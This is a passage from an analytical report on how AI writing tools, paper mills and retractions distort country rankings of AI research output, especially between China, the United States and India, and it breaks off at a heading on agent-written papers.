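Paper counts can also enter an index indirectly, as part of another index. India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute under the Ministry of Finance, averages patents, private investment and the IMF's preparedness score. It doesn't count papers separately, but the IMF's score includes a paper count. *Quantifying the AI Gap*, an index comparing the United States with Chinese regions, takes publication data from several sources, including Stanford's AI Index, so it may inherit the missing-affiliation problem that distorts China's share there.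 It also uses Microsoft Academic, a catalogue that Microsoft retired at the end of 2021.

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) scores each indicator against fixed high and low values, such as an international benchmark or a policy goal. This avoids one weakness of the Stanford formula, because extra papers in one country don't change another country's score. They still raise the score of the country that publishes them, at least until it reaches the upper value.

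The OECD released its own index in February 2026. It combines 28 AI-specific indicators and shows how far member countries have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI policy (OECD, 2026). China and India aren't members, so the index can't be used to compare the United States with China, whatever weight it gives to papers. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) compared the United States, China and France, and took preparedness scores for all three from the IMF's index.

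### What governments take from the counts

China's government also has a composite index, which is less favorable to China than ASPI's. In July 2026, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49 (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). The institute compiles the index with Peking University, using 41 indicators for 46 countries. The American lead shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. Li Xiuquan, a researcher at the institute, said China still trails in areas including its stock of AI computing power and its number of highly cited papers at top AI conferences.

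ASPI, by contrast, uses a different set of papers and has China publishing more than three times as many high-impact machine learning papers as any other country. It includes a tenth of the papers in a broad field, while the Chinese institute looks at the most cited work at a few selective conferences. China's lead seems to depend on how wide a set of papers the analyst counts, and the conferences in the narrower set publish much of the research behind leading AI models.

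In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which noted that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and invention patents. The State Council cited this as evidence of a good foundation for AI, but acknowledged that China lacked major original results and was weak in core algorithms and high-end chips.

The US government used a similar statistic as a warning. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of October 2016 compared countries by journal articles that mentioned deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The United States no longer led, even when the comparison included only articles with at least one citation, a very low bar that a citation from a colleague or from the author's own next paper would clear. Both governments used their figures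 to introduce programmes of state-backed research, although China's rising count was good news only for China.

State media can be more selective. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) reported on Stanford's latest AI Index. The article says that the United States still produces more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, but the headline mentions only China's leads. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Xinhua's figures were accurate, but its headline alone gives a different picture from Stanford's.

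Other official uses are more routine. The European Commission's AI Watch index covers publications, patents and EU-funded projects. Puerta Pereira notes that it analyses each indicator separately and produces no overall ranking, so a strong paper count can't hide a weak result elsewhere. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) builds on a taxonomy from CGEE, a Brazilian policy research centre, and lists AI papers alongside patents, researchers, postgraduate programmes and revenue from AI products. A government that tracks its progress this way could still credit its strategy for papers that cheaper writing tools produced.

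### Forecasts

In March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published a forecast based on more than two million AI papers. They projected that, if trends continued, China would pass the United States in the most cited half of papers in 2019, the most cited 10% in 2020, and the most cited 1% by 2025. They also warned that American obstacles to foreign students and scholars would probably speed this up.

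In hindsight, the forecast that China would overtake the United States in the top 10% of papers in 2020 looks about right for AI as a whole, but it was too early for natural language processing, one of the field's most important branches. ASPI also counts the top 10% of papers, and by 2023 it already ranked China first in AI research, according to Asia Times. In natural language processing, the United States kept a narrow lead until the 2021–25 window. Five-year windows can't show exactly when China moved ahead.

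The forecast for the top 1% looks premature. The Chinese institute's 2026 report still puts China behind in highly cited papers at top conferences. This measure is narrower than the Allen Institute's because it leaves out journals and smaller conferences, but of these comparisons it comes closest to measuring the most influential papers. Extrapolation worked better for the broad group of well-cited papers than for the top 1%.

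Forecasters also try to predict paper counts. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users to estimate how many manuscripts on natural language processing would appear on arXiv between January 2021 and January 2030. The question covers a field rather than a country, but it shows the problem with using counts to measure progress. Someone who foresaw that AI would make manuscripts easy to write could predict the number well while knowing little about how the research was advancing.

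Other forecasters don't use paper counts to compare countries. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, compares China with the United States by computing power and by how many months China's best models trail. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind. A surge in machine-produced papers wouldn't affect those figures, though a miscount of smuggled chips could.

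## How AI writing tools raise paper output, and by how much in different countries

AI writing tools raise a country's share of the world's papers only if they help its researchers more than they help everyone else's. Most researchers who have measured the effect find that the tools help authors from non-English-speaking countries most, although they disagree about the size of the gain. Even the larger estimates, which are based on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, imply that a country's share would shift by only a few percentage points.

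### Detecting AI-assisted text in a large body of papers

Many authors don't disclose using a language model, so researchers estimate its use from vocabulary. Language models use certain words, such as "delve" and "underscores", unusually often. If those words become much more common after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI help is the most likely reason.

The method also works with ordinary words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, projected from the trend of 2018 to 2022 that 33% of biomedical abstracts would contain the word "these" in December 2025. In fact 50% did. The gap of 17 points is a minimum for AI use, and a low one, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. If *q* is the observed frequency and *p* the expected one, a better minimum is

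β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

Holzwarth and colleagues repeated this with sets drawn from 379 such words and kept the highest reliable minimum. In simulations, the result came within two percentage points of the true share. They estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by December 2025.

Word counts are much less reliable for identifying a single AI-assisted paper than for estimating the share of AI-assisted papers in a large collection. Suppose 25% of abstracts are AI-assisted, and the word "these" appears in all of them and in 33% of the rest. An abstract containing the word then has only about a 50% chance of being AI-assisted. But with 10,000 abstracts, the standard error of the estimated share is below one percentage point, because chance differences between abstracts largely cancel out.

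A second method, from Liang and colleagues, estimates the share of sentences that a model wrote or rewrote. Researchers take papers from before ChatGPT, have a language model rewrite them, and record how often each word appears in the two versions. They then treat newer text as a mixture of human and AI writing and find the AI share, α, that makes its sentences most probable. The probability of each sentence is (1 − α) × P + α × Q, where P is its probability in human writing and Q its probability in AI writing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, a 2026 paper that uses the method, reports errors below 3.5% in earlier tests.

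Errors that affect a whole country do not cancel out. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the mixture method to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Using one word list for the whole world, they wrongly estimated about 9% AI text in American papers and at most 1% in Russian ones, because American scientists already wrote more like a language model. Separate lists for each country and field removed most of these differences. For papers from 2025, the worldwide list overstates AI use in the United States, the United Kingdom and, to a lesser extent, China, and understates it in Russia, Brazil and Japan.

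### How much more adopters publish

The best-known estimate of the effect on output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). They ran a mixture detector on the abstracts and counted an author as an adopter of AI writing tools from the month of their first flagged abstract. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who were not flagged. The comparison covered 168,553 authors in all.

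Adopters of AI writing tools increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. To see whether language mattered, the team grouped authors by name and institution, a rough guide to who grew up speaking English.

| Gain in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
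| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The 43.0% figure, from the paper's main text, is uncertain because a chart caption gives 37.7% for the same group and 43.0% for all authors with East Asian names.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gains. Researchers chose whether and when to adopt AI writing tools, and someone about to write several papers has more reason to try one. The team also excluded the core AI subfields, so that the boom in AI research wouldn't look like an effect of the tools. The estimates therefore leave out most of the papers that national AI rankings count. The data end before the arrival of reasoning models and of agents that can carry out long tasks.

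#### The dispute over dating adoption

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the way the original study dates adoption creates an apparent gain in output by itself. If a detector flags 15% of papers at random, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 15% chance of being labelled an "adopter" that month, while an author who posts five has a 56% chance. The recorded adoption month therefore tends to be a busy one. The month before it, which serves as the baseline, tends to be quiet because by definition it contains no flagged paper, so ordinary output afterwards looks like an increase.

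One reanalysis replaced the AI detector with one that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". This produced an apparent gain in paper output of about 45%, while rebuilding the original analysis with an AI detector gave about 43%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the effect exists but say it is too small to explain their result. They identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the same months of 2022. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so it would include any general rise in submissions. A more cautious design, which counts future adopters among the controls,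 gives an increase of about 7%, which the team treats as a lower bound.

A gain of 7% to 25% therefore looks like a safer estimate for 2024 than the original 36.2%. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that Filimonovic and colleagues found gains of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 among social and behavioural scientists. They too inferred AI use from the text of papers, so some of the same doubts apply.

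The dispute also affects the gap between groups. In Renault and colleagues' simplest model, the false gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, where *p* is the share of papers that the detector flags. If it flags 15% of one group's papers and 30% of another's, the false gains are 18% and 43%. Authors at Asian institutions could therefore show a larger gain partly because they use the tools more often, even if each use helps them no more than it helps others.

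A gain in papers per author does not always mean more papers in total. If ten researchers write ten papers in pairs, each has two papers on average. If they write the same ten papers in teams of three, the average rises 50%, to three. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, a study of 17 million papers, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) found that output per author had fallen over the long run once they divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

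### Which countries use the tools most

Liu and colleagues applied the mixture method to introductions and discussions in two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024 (*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists*). The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting values must be mostly false positives because they date from before ChatGPT, so the rises of 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points are more informative than the final levels.

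The increase was larger where fewer people speak English well. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, the average share rose by 0.102 in papers from China and by 0.035 in papers from the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency among countries where English isn't the main language. Comparing each country with its own past removes some of the error that Wu and Yao identified.

Holzwarth and colleagues also find a wide gap between countries, though they count papers with any sign of AI help rather than AI-written sentences. In 2025, the share of such papers was 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom. It was 37% for countries with mostly native English speakers and 72% for the rest. Some of the country figures may be too low because they used the same list of words for every country.

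Liu and colleagues found only a modest link between an author's increased AI use and increased output, though it was somewhat stronger in non-English-speaking countries. Heavy use doesn't necessarily lead to more papers, because researchers can use a chatbot to polish papers they would have written anyway. Average output fell slightly after 2022, perhaps because the pandemic's temporary boost to publishing had ended.

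### What happened to total output

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for breaks in trends across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines, fitting one straight line up to 2022 and another afterwards. Most trends continued, including those in lexical diversity, the use of scientific terms and the average number of authors per paper, but the number of computer science papers was an exception. The table shows how much the annual total grew each year.

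| Where the authors work | Papers added per year, 2015–2022 | Papers added per year, after 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1,030 | 4,536 | 4.4 |
| North America | 1,202 | 3,501 | 2.9 |
| Europe | 975 | 2,099 | 2.2 |
| More than one continent | 945 | 2,760 | 2.9 |
| Elsewhere | 104 | 202 | 1.9 |

Asia's share of the annual increase rose from 24% to 35%, while North America's stayed close to 27% and Europe's fell from 23% to 16%. Asia was also the only region where growth sped up significantly in computer science, mathematics and physics alike.

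These figures may exaggerate the break in 2022 because they fit straight lines to growth that could be exponential. A field that grows by a steady 20% a year adds about 2.4 times as many papers per year from 2022 to 2025 as from 2015 to 2022. Europe's ratio is below that, and North America's is not far above it. Asia's is harder to explain by steady growth, unless its computer science was already growing much faster.

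The growth of AI research is another likely cause of the rise in papers. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, separated arXiv papers with a computer science label from those without one. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number without the label grew by 8.1% a year, in line with arXiv's long-run rate. The number with the label grew by 24% a year, and the number in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by 47% a year. Contaldi concluded that the boom in AI research explains all of the acceleration in those years, and that chatbots had no detectable effect on the number of papers in other fields.

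Adopters of AI writing tools can publish more without a visible rise in a field's total output. Suppose adopters wrote 30% of a field's papers and their output rose by 17%. The field's total would rise by about 5%, spread over two years or more, and arXiv's monthly counts normally vary from their trend by about that much. Author-level data can reveal such a gain. In a national count of AI papers, the effect of the tools is also mixed with a much larger rise in the number of people working on AI.

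### How much a country's share would change

Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers, and every researcher in both adopts AI writing tools. If output rises by 43.0% in the first country and 23.7% in the second, as in the arXiv figures, the first publishes 1,430 papers and the second 1,237. Total output grows by a third, but the first country's share rises only from 50% to 53.6%.

In general, let *s* be the first country's original share, and let *G₁* and *G₂* be the factors by which output grows there and in the rest of the world. The new share is

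s′ = s × G₁ / (s × G₁ + (1 − s) × G₂)

and the change in share is

s′ − s = s × (1 − s) × (G₁ − G₂) / (s × G₁ + (1 − s) × G₂)

A country's share of papers changes only if its output grows by a different factor than other countries' combined output. Each growth factor equals 1 + *a* × *g*, where *a* is the fraction of output that comes from adopters of AI writing tools and *g* is their proportional gain.

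China had 29.2% of the AI papers with a known country in 2024. If writing tools raised its output by 43.0% and everyone else's by 23.7%, its share would rise to 32.3%. That probably overstates the change, because much of the rest of the world also writes English as a second language. Missing affiliations had a larger effect than this estimate, lowering China's published share by more than five points between two editions of the AI Index.

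The first country's share depends on which gains go into the formula. It rises to 57.5% with the bioRxiv gains of 89.3% and 40.0%, and to 52.7% with an arXiv gain of 37.7% instead of 43.0%. If both arXiv gains are half as large as reported, which is plausible given the dispute over dating, it rises to 52.1%.

The gap is wider when adoption is unequal than when everyone adopts, because fewer researchers in the second country get any gain. A rough reading of the biomedical figures for 2025 would suggest that adopters produce 72% of the first country's output and 37% of the second's. With those rates, the arXiv gains would give the first country 54.6% of the two countries' combined papers. Part of its lead would then disappear as adoption in the second country caught up.

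#### What could make the shift larger

Agents can do much more than polish prose, so they could raise output far more than the early chatbots did. Contaldi found that papers without a computer science label ran 17% above their trend between December 2025 and September 2026, after the release of models that could work through long tasks on their own. Mathematics papers without that label rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. If two countries started with equal output, and one doubled its output while the other gained 23.7%, the first would produce 61.8% of their combined total. If both doubled their output, each would still produce half.

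Countries whose researchers can't afford the best models, or can't legally use them, would lose share of published papers to countries whose researchers can. Agents may help native English speakers as much as anyone, because they take over calculation and proof as well as writing. The countries that gained the most from chatbots therefore won't necessarily gain the most from agents.

Contaldi attributes about two thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to an increase in the number of authors, and single-author papers in the field rose by 70% in the first nine months of 2026. Nee and colleagues, who independently found the surge in mathematics, report that the share of authors with five or more submissions in eight months also rose, from 2.45% to 3.80%. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi saw no reduction in volume during the first three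 weeks of the limit, as would be expected if most new authors post only one or two papers.

So far there is no such surge in AI research. Contaldi found no break in 2026 in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence and for language processing, and both ran below their earlier, very steep trends. One possible reason is that AI papers often need experiments on expensive computers, and an agent can plan and run the experiments but cannot supply the computers. A rise of 40% a year could also hide a modest contribution from agents.

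### Whether the rise corrects an old undercount

Some of the extra papers may report research that language barriers would previously have kept unpublished. Researchers who aren't native English speakers spend much more time writing and revising, and journals reject their work more often because of language, according to research cited in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026). *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) notes that many have paid for professional editing or spent time at English-speaking institutions to improve their chances. If a Korean chemist did as much good research as a British one but published less because of the language, paper counts from before AI writing tools understated Korea's research.

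The old gap in English-language publishing could be large. The Scientist's *How English-Centric Metrics Distort Global Scientific Productivity* reports that Tatsuya Amano's team found women early in their careers had published up to 45% fewer English-language papers than men with comparable experience. For women who weren't native English speakers, the gap was roughly 60%. These figures combine the effects of sex and language, and the team also found differences by national income, so they don't measure how much of the gap a writing tool could close.

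In the worked example, the first country's output rose 15.6% relative to the second's (1.43 divided by 1.237). This gain would be purely a correction if language barriers had previously kept the first country's researchers from publishing about 13.5% of the papers their work deserved. If they had lost a smaller share, some of the gain would be inflation, and if they had lost a larger share, the count would still understate their work.

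AI writing tools also raise output among native English speakers, who had no language barrier to remove. On arXiv their gain was 23.7%, more than half the 43.0% gain of authors at Asian institutions. The simplest explanation is that the tools save everyone time, and this part of the gain raises output without correcting a language disadvantage. Whether it represents more research depends on what people do with the time saved. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a lower chance of acceptance by a journal or conference among AI-assisted manuscripts, but a higher chance among other manuscripts. Acceptance by June 2024 is an imperfect measure of quality, but the reversal suggests that polished writing had become a poor guide to the quality of the research.

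Other evidence suggests that the tools widen the gap between native and non-native English speakers. Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, studied 4,582 computer scientists at leading American universities and found that native speakers published more with the tools than their non-native colleagues. Scientists who already work in the United States may have solved most of their language problems, so the result may not apply to someone in Seoul or São Paulo. But it comes from computer science, the field closest to the one that national AI rankings measure.

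Journals may also limit growth in the total number of papers. Rutzer, an economist who studied the change, told Science Business in *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers* that fairer competition may displace weaker authors from English-speaking countries whose main advantage was their language. If a journal prints 100 papers a year and ten places pass from these authors to better researchers elsewhere, the total stays at 100, but the English-speaking countries' share falls by ten percentage points and the count becomes a better measure of research strength. Preprint servers have no fixed number of places, so a database that includes them would count both the new papers and the weaker ones.

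## Paper mills and retracted papers in national totals

Paper mills have probably inflated China's count of AI papers more than America's, but not by enough to account for China's lead. They could more easily change the ranking of countries with similar counts, such as India and the United States. Both judgments depend on how many mill papers journals have missed, which has been studied mostly in medicine.

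### How a mill gets a paper into print

Mills favour manuscripts they can make from a template. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, described a template that suits them well, which uses a public American health survey to link a single measurement to a single disease. Changing either one yields another paper. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes mills that run public data through a standard analysis, have AI write the introduction and discussion, and sell the result with guaranteed authorship. Other mills invent the data or reuse images from earlier papers.

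The mill then sells places on the author list. For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, whose main customers are in India, Iraq, Central Asia and Eastern Europe. The median price was $788 for first author and $420 for fifth. At median prices, five places on one paper would bring in about $3,000. The Indian business offered almost exclusively articles in small regional journals and in conference proceedings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes a lot of computing research. It also sold places on patents.

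The paper still has to get past a journal's editors and reviewers. Some mills supply fake reviewers or bribe editors, and *BuyTheBy* cites an investigation in which a mill offered one editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. The publisher Hindawi is an extreme case. After Wiley bought it in 2021, Hindawi launched many special issues run by guest editors from outside its journals. *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hindawi later retracted 11,371 papers, 99.7% of them from special issues. Seven guest editors had each handled more than 200 of the retracted papers, and one of them was apparently a doctoral student whose identity had been stolen.

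When a database drops a compromised journal, mills can move to another. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, followed a company called ARDA that guarantees publication in the journals it lists. Its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024. Scopus, a publication database, included 39 of the journals on the 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA removed many of the dropped journals from its list and added new ones.

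### What language models changed

Paper mills used to employ people with PhDs to prepare their articles and now also have AI write them, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account. Some also ran copied text through paraphrasing software, which left odd expressions such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Researchers call these "tortured phrases" and search for them to find suspect papers. Language models paraphrase fluently, so such phrases are becoming rarer.

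Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing a fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review stays expensive. This is true of writing the text, but a mill also has to pay for access to a journal. Nearly two thirds of the advertisements in *BuyTheBy* mention Scopus, presumably because buyers' employers reward papers in databases like it. An unreviewed preprint would be worth much less to buyers. Mills therefore add mostly to a country's count of reviewed papers. Peer review might stop other machine-produced papers, but mills sell a way around it.

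### How fast mill papers are growing

Richardson, Hong and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected mill products into a set of 32,786 papers. The annual number of such papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. If both rates continued, the mills' share of the literature would grow eightfold in five years. That share starts low, since the whole set equals about 0.6% of the 5.6 million articles published in 2020 alone. But the set contains only papers that someone has noticed, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could account for part of the growth. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* reports estimates that mills produced between 2% and 46% of manuscripts submitted to journals from 2019 to 2021, a range too wide to help much.

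The best figures by country come from retractions. *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Cheng, Yang and Allen, 2026) counts 10,409 retracted mill papers up to 2024, of which 9,137 (87.8%) came from China. Common keywords were biomedical in 2011–2016 but had shifted to "model", "data" and "algorithm" by 2021–2024. Hindawi's mass retractions probably dominate these results. Mainland Chinese authors appeared on 88.5% of the retracted Hindawi papers in the Web of Science, and the study's retractions spiked in 2023, when Hindawi issued most of its notices. Mills serving Russia or Iraq may look small in this data because no publisher has investigated them as thoroughly.

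In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden jumps in output rather than retractions. They counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets, used the 2014–2022 trend to forecast the counts for 2023–2025, and compared the forecast with the actual counts. For nine datasets, the number of papers rose above the forecast's 95% confidence range, and the titles became more formulaic. In 2025 there were 23,005 papers on these nine datasets, three times the number in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast.

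China's share of these papers, judged by the last author's employer, rose from 27% to 45% in three years, while the American share fell from 25% to 19%. Other countries gained too. Papers by Pakistani authors using one American public-health database, CDC WONDER, went from 1 to 553. Some of the growth may be legitimate, and Spick and colleagues cannot distinguish papers produced by mills from those that individuals produced with a chatbot. This distinction hardly matters for a national count, because either kind of paper adds one to the total.

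China's increase of 8,679 papers equals only about 1.2% of the roughly 735,000 papers a year that the Web of Science credited to mainland China in 2021 and 2022. Spick and colleagues examined only health data, so these numbers can't be applied directly to AI, although the same method should work in machine learning, which has public datasets and ready-made software.

### The evidence from computing

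Publishers retract papers at a much higher rate in computing than in most fields. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) matched retracted journal articles from 2000 to 2024 to their subjects. Publishers had retracted 34.0 of every 10,000 articles in electrical engineering and computer science, against 11.8 across all fields. The rate for articles published in the field's worst year was 162.9 per 10,000.

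Human-computer interaction was the extreme case, where 1,626 of the 3,445 articles published in 2022 were retracted. Most of the subject's retractions over the whole period came from one narrow topic, AI-enhanced learning, which a database could easily have counted as AI research. Fake peer review played a part in 94% of the subject's retractions. The problem has continued elsewhere in computing. The *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* alone had 1,041 retractions in 2025, according to the blog post *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026).

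Zhou and colleagues left out conference papers, which matter more in AI than in most fields. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers 46,087 retractions and includes conference papers. IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) are the main computing societies among the ten publishers.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | China's share of papers | China's share of retractions |
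|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320.0 | 28.2% | 86.6% |
| IEEE | 17.7 | 25.9% | 91.6% |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 15.5% | 43.8% |
| ACM | 5.7 | 16.9% | 97.2% |
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 17.8% | 33.2% |

China's share of retractions is highest where publishers have retracted papers in bulk. ACM's figure comes almost entirely from two conference proceedings that it withdrew in 2021. At Elsevier, where retractions have grown steadily, China's share of retractions is about 1.9 times its share of papers, compared with 3.5 times at IEEE. Chinese authors are overrepresented among retractions everywhere, but the size of the gap depends partly on which events a publisher chose to investigate.

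Removing the retracted papers would barely change the national shares. China's share of IEEE's papers would fall from 25.9% to 25.8%, and its share of Hindawi's from 28.2% to 26.3%.

Undetected papers could matter more, but there is little direct evidence on how many of them are about AI. Richardson and colleagues flagged 183 of 19,969 IEEE conferences for having unusually many papers with tortured phrases. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports such phrases in 2 of 101 sampled papers, which implies a true rate between 0.2% and 7%. Tortured phrases suggest disguised copying but don't prove that a paper came from a mill, and searching for them would miss fluent mill papers.

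### Whether mills could change a national ranking

A deliberately high estimate of mill papers uses computing's worst year, when publishers retracted 1.6% of articles. Richardson and colleagues expect only about a quarter of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted, so multiplying the retraction rate by four gives a mill-paper share of 6.5%. At that rate, about 16,800 of the roughly 258,000 AI papers of 2024 would have come from mills. If China produced 87.8% of them, as in the retraction data, about 14,800 would be Chinese.

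China had 29.2% of the AI papers with a known country. If the papers with no known country are distributed in the same way, China's total is about 75,300. Subtracting the mill papers leaves 60,600, or 25.1% of the reduced world total. The American share would rise from 12.0% to at most 12.8%, so China would still have almost twice as many papers. Even if none of America's AI papers came from mills, 59% of China's would have to for the two totals to be equal.

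India's position is much less secure, because on the same basis it leads the United States by about 1,000 papers, roughly 3% of India's total. The order would reverse if the share of paper-mill papers were just over three percentage points higher in India than in the United States, and a gap of that size is plausible. *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* reports 922 retractions for India that year and 297 for the United States, although those figures cover all fields, not only AI.

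Mills could also distort trends. If they supplied 2% of a country's papers one year and 4% the next, the country's count would rise by about 2% with no additional research. The world's count of AI papers grew by only 6.3% in 2024, so an error of that size would matter.

### Why retraction corrects so little

Retractions often come too late to affect a national count. In Oppenlaender's data, the median delay between publication and retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days at PLoS. Hindawi took 526 days on average, so a paper published in December 2024 with the same delay would have counted as sound until May 2026.

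Most suspect papers are not retracted. Publishers had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex, and 34.1% of a separate group of 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers. Shared images are strong evidence that the experiments did not take place as described.

Databases also record retractions differently. OpenAlex correctly labels almost all of them, so an analyst using it could easily exclude retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports correct labels for 392 of 397 in a sample. The Web of Science stopped covering 19 Hindawi journals in March 2023, before most of the retractions, and so holds only 2,796 notices for 11,080 retracted papers. An analyst relying on those notices would miss about three quarters of them.

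National rates vary accordingly. Sebo and Sebo (2025) put the retracted share of China's output at 0.17% for 1996–2023, and the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP gives 0.3% for 2014–2024. The *2025 Annual report* of RetractBASE, a Spanish database, gives 0.39%. China does not have the highest rate in any of the rankings. Sebo and Sebo place Ethiopia first with 0.35%, and RetractBASE places Saudi Arabia first with 0.48%. Ethiopanorama's *Research Integrity* reports that an analysis of 2022–2024 by Achal Agrawal, an Indian data scientist, also puts Ethiopia first, followed by Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and China.

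A high retraction rate may mean more fraud or better policing. Zhou and colleagues point to stem-cell research, where known fraudulent heart studies have not led to the expected retractions. Subtracting retracted papers from each country's total would therefore penalise countries whose researchers publish in the journals that check most carefully.

### Incentives and reforms

Authors buy papers because employers reward them for publishing. In a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China, cited by Richardson and colleagues, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write their papers, or writing papers for others. One hospital in Shandong had more than 5% of its papers from 2014 to 2024 retracted, according to Slashdot's summary of an analysis in Nature.

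China's leading universities are much less involved in paper mills. The 50 most productive institutions contributed to 55% of mainland China's papers in 2021 and 2022, but only 18.6% of its retracted Hindawi papers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the researchers who wrote the retracted papers don't represent Chinese researchers in general. Mills have therefore probably added little to the output of the institutions most likely to train China's AI researchers, even if they have added to the national total.

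Universities have their own reasons to tolerate the practice. In Murray (2026), *The quiet crisis in academic publishing*, Agrawal explains that global rankings reward research output and citations, and that a better rank brings more students and higher fees. He says most universities profit from a high volume of publications, so cracking down would cost them money.

China has tried to change these incentives. Many of its universities paid cash bonuses for papers in indexed journals until February 2020, when two ministries told them to stop and to rely less on paper counts in promotions. China began cracking down on paper mills in 2021, and the Shandong hospital disciplined 35 researchers that year. China's supreme court has since told lower courts to act against the mills.

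The results so far are discouraging. Three quarters of the retracted Hindawi papers appeared in 2022, two years after the ban on bonuses. The number of papers using the nine health datasets grew 4.2-fold in China between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.9-fold elsewhere. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the reforms, but paper mills evidently still had many customers.

India's national university ranking began deducting marks for retracted papers in 2025. *Surge in retractions puts India's quality of research under lens* (News Arena India, 2026) reports 887 Indian retractions that year, but many of these must concern papers published before the penalty began, so it is too early to judge its effect. Agrawal told Murray that such penalties treat a symptom. They may also backfire, because a university loses marks only if a journal retracts the paper, and so has a reason to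 contest retractions as well as to prevent fraud.

Other governments have targeted journals. In 2023, Malaysia barred researchers at public universities from using government funds to publish with Hindawi. Norway and Finland downgraded several Hindawi journals, so papers in them no longer earn national credit. These measures make a bought paper less valuable, but only once a journal's problems are widely known. By then, a mill may already be selling places in another journal.

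## Papers written by AI agents, and whether conference review filters them out

Counting only papers accepted by leading AI conferences excludes much of the lowest-effort machine-produced work, but a country can still raise its share by submitting more. Many conferences accept a fairly steady fraction of submissions, and reviewers often can't tell from a manuscript whether the experiments were sound. Some agent-written papers are also better than most human-written ones, but a count gives them no extra weight.

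### How an agent turns an idea into a paper

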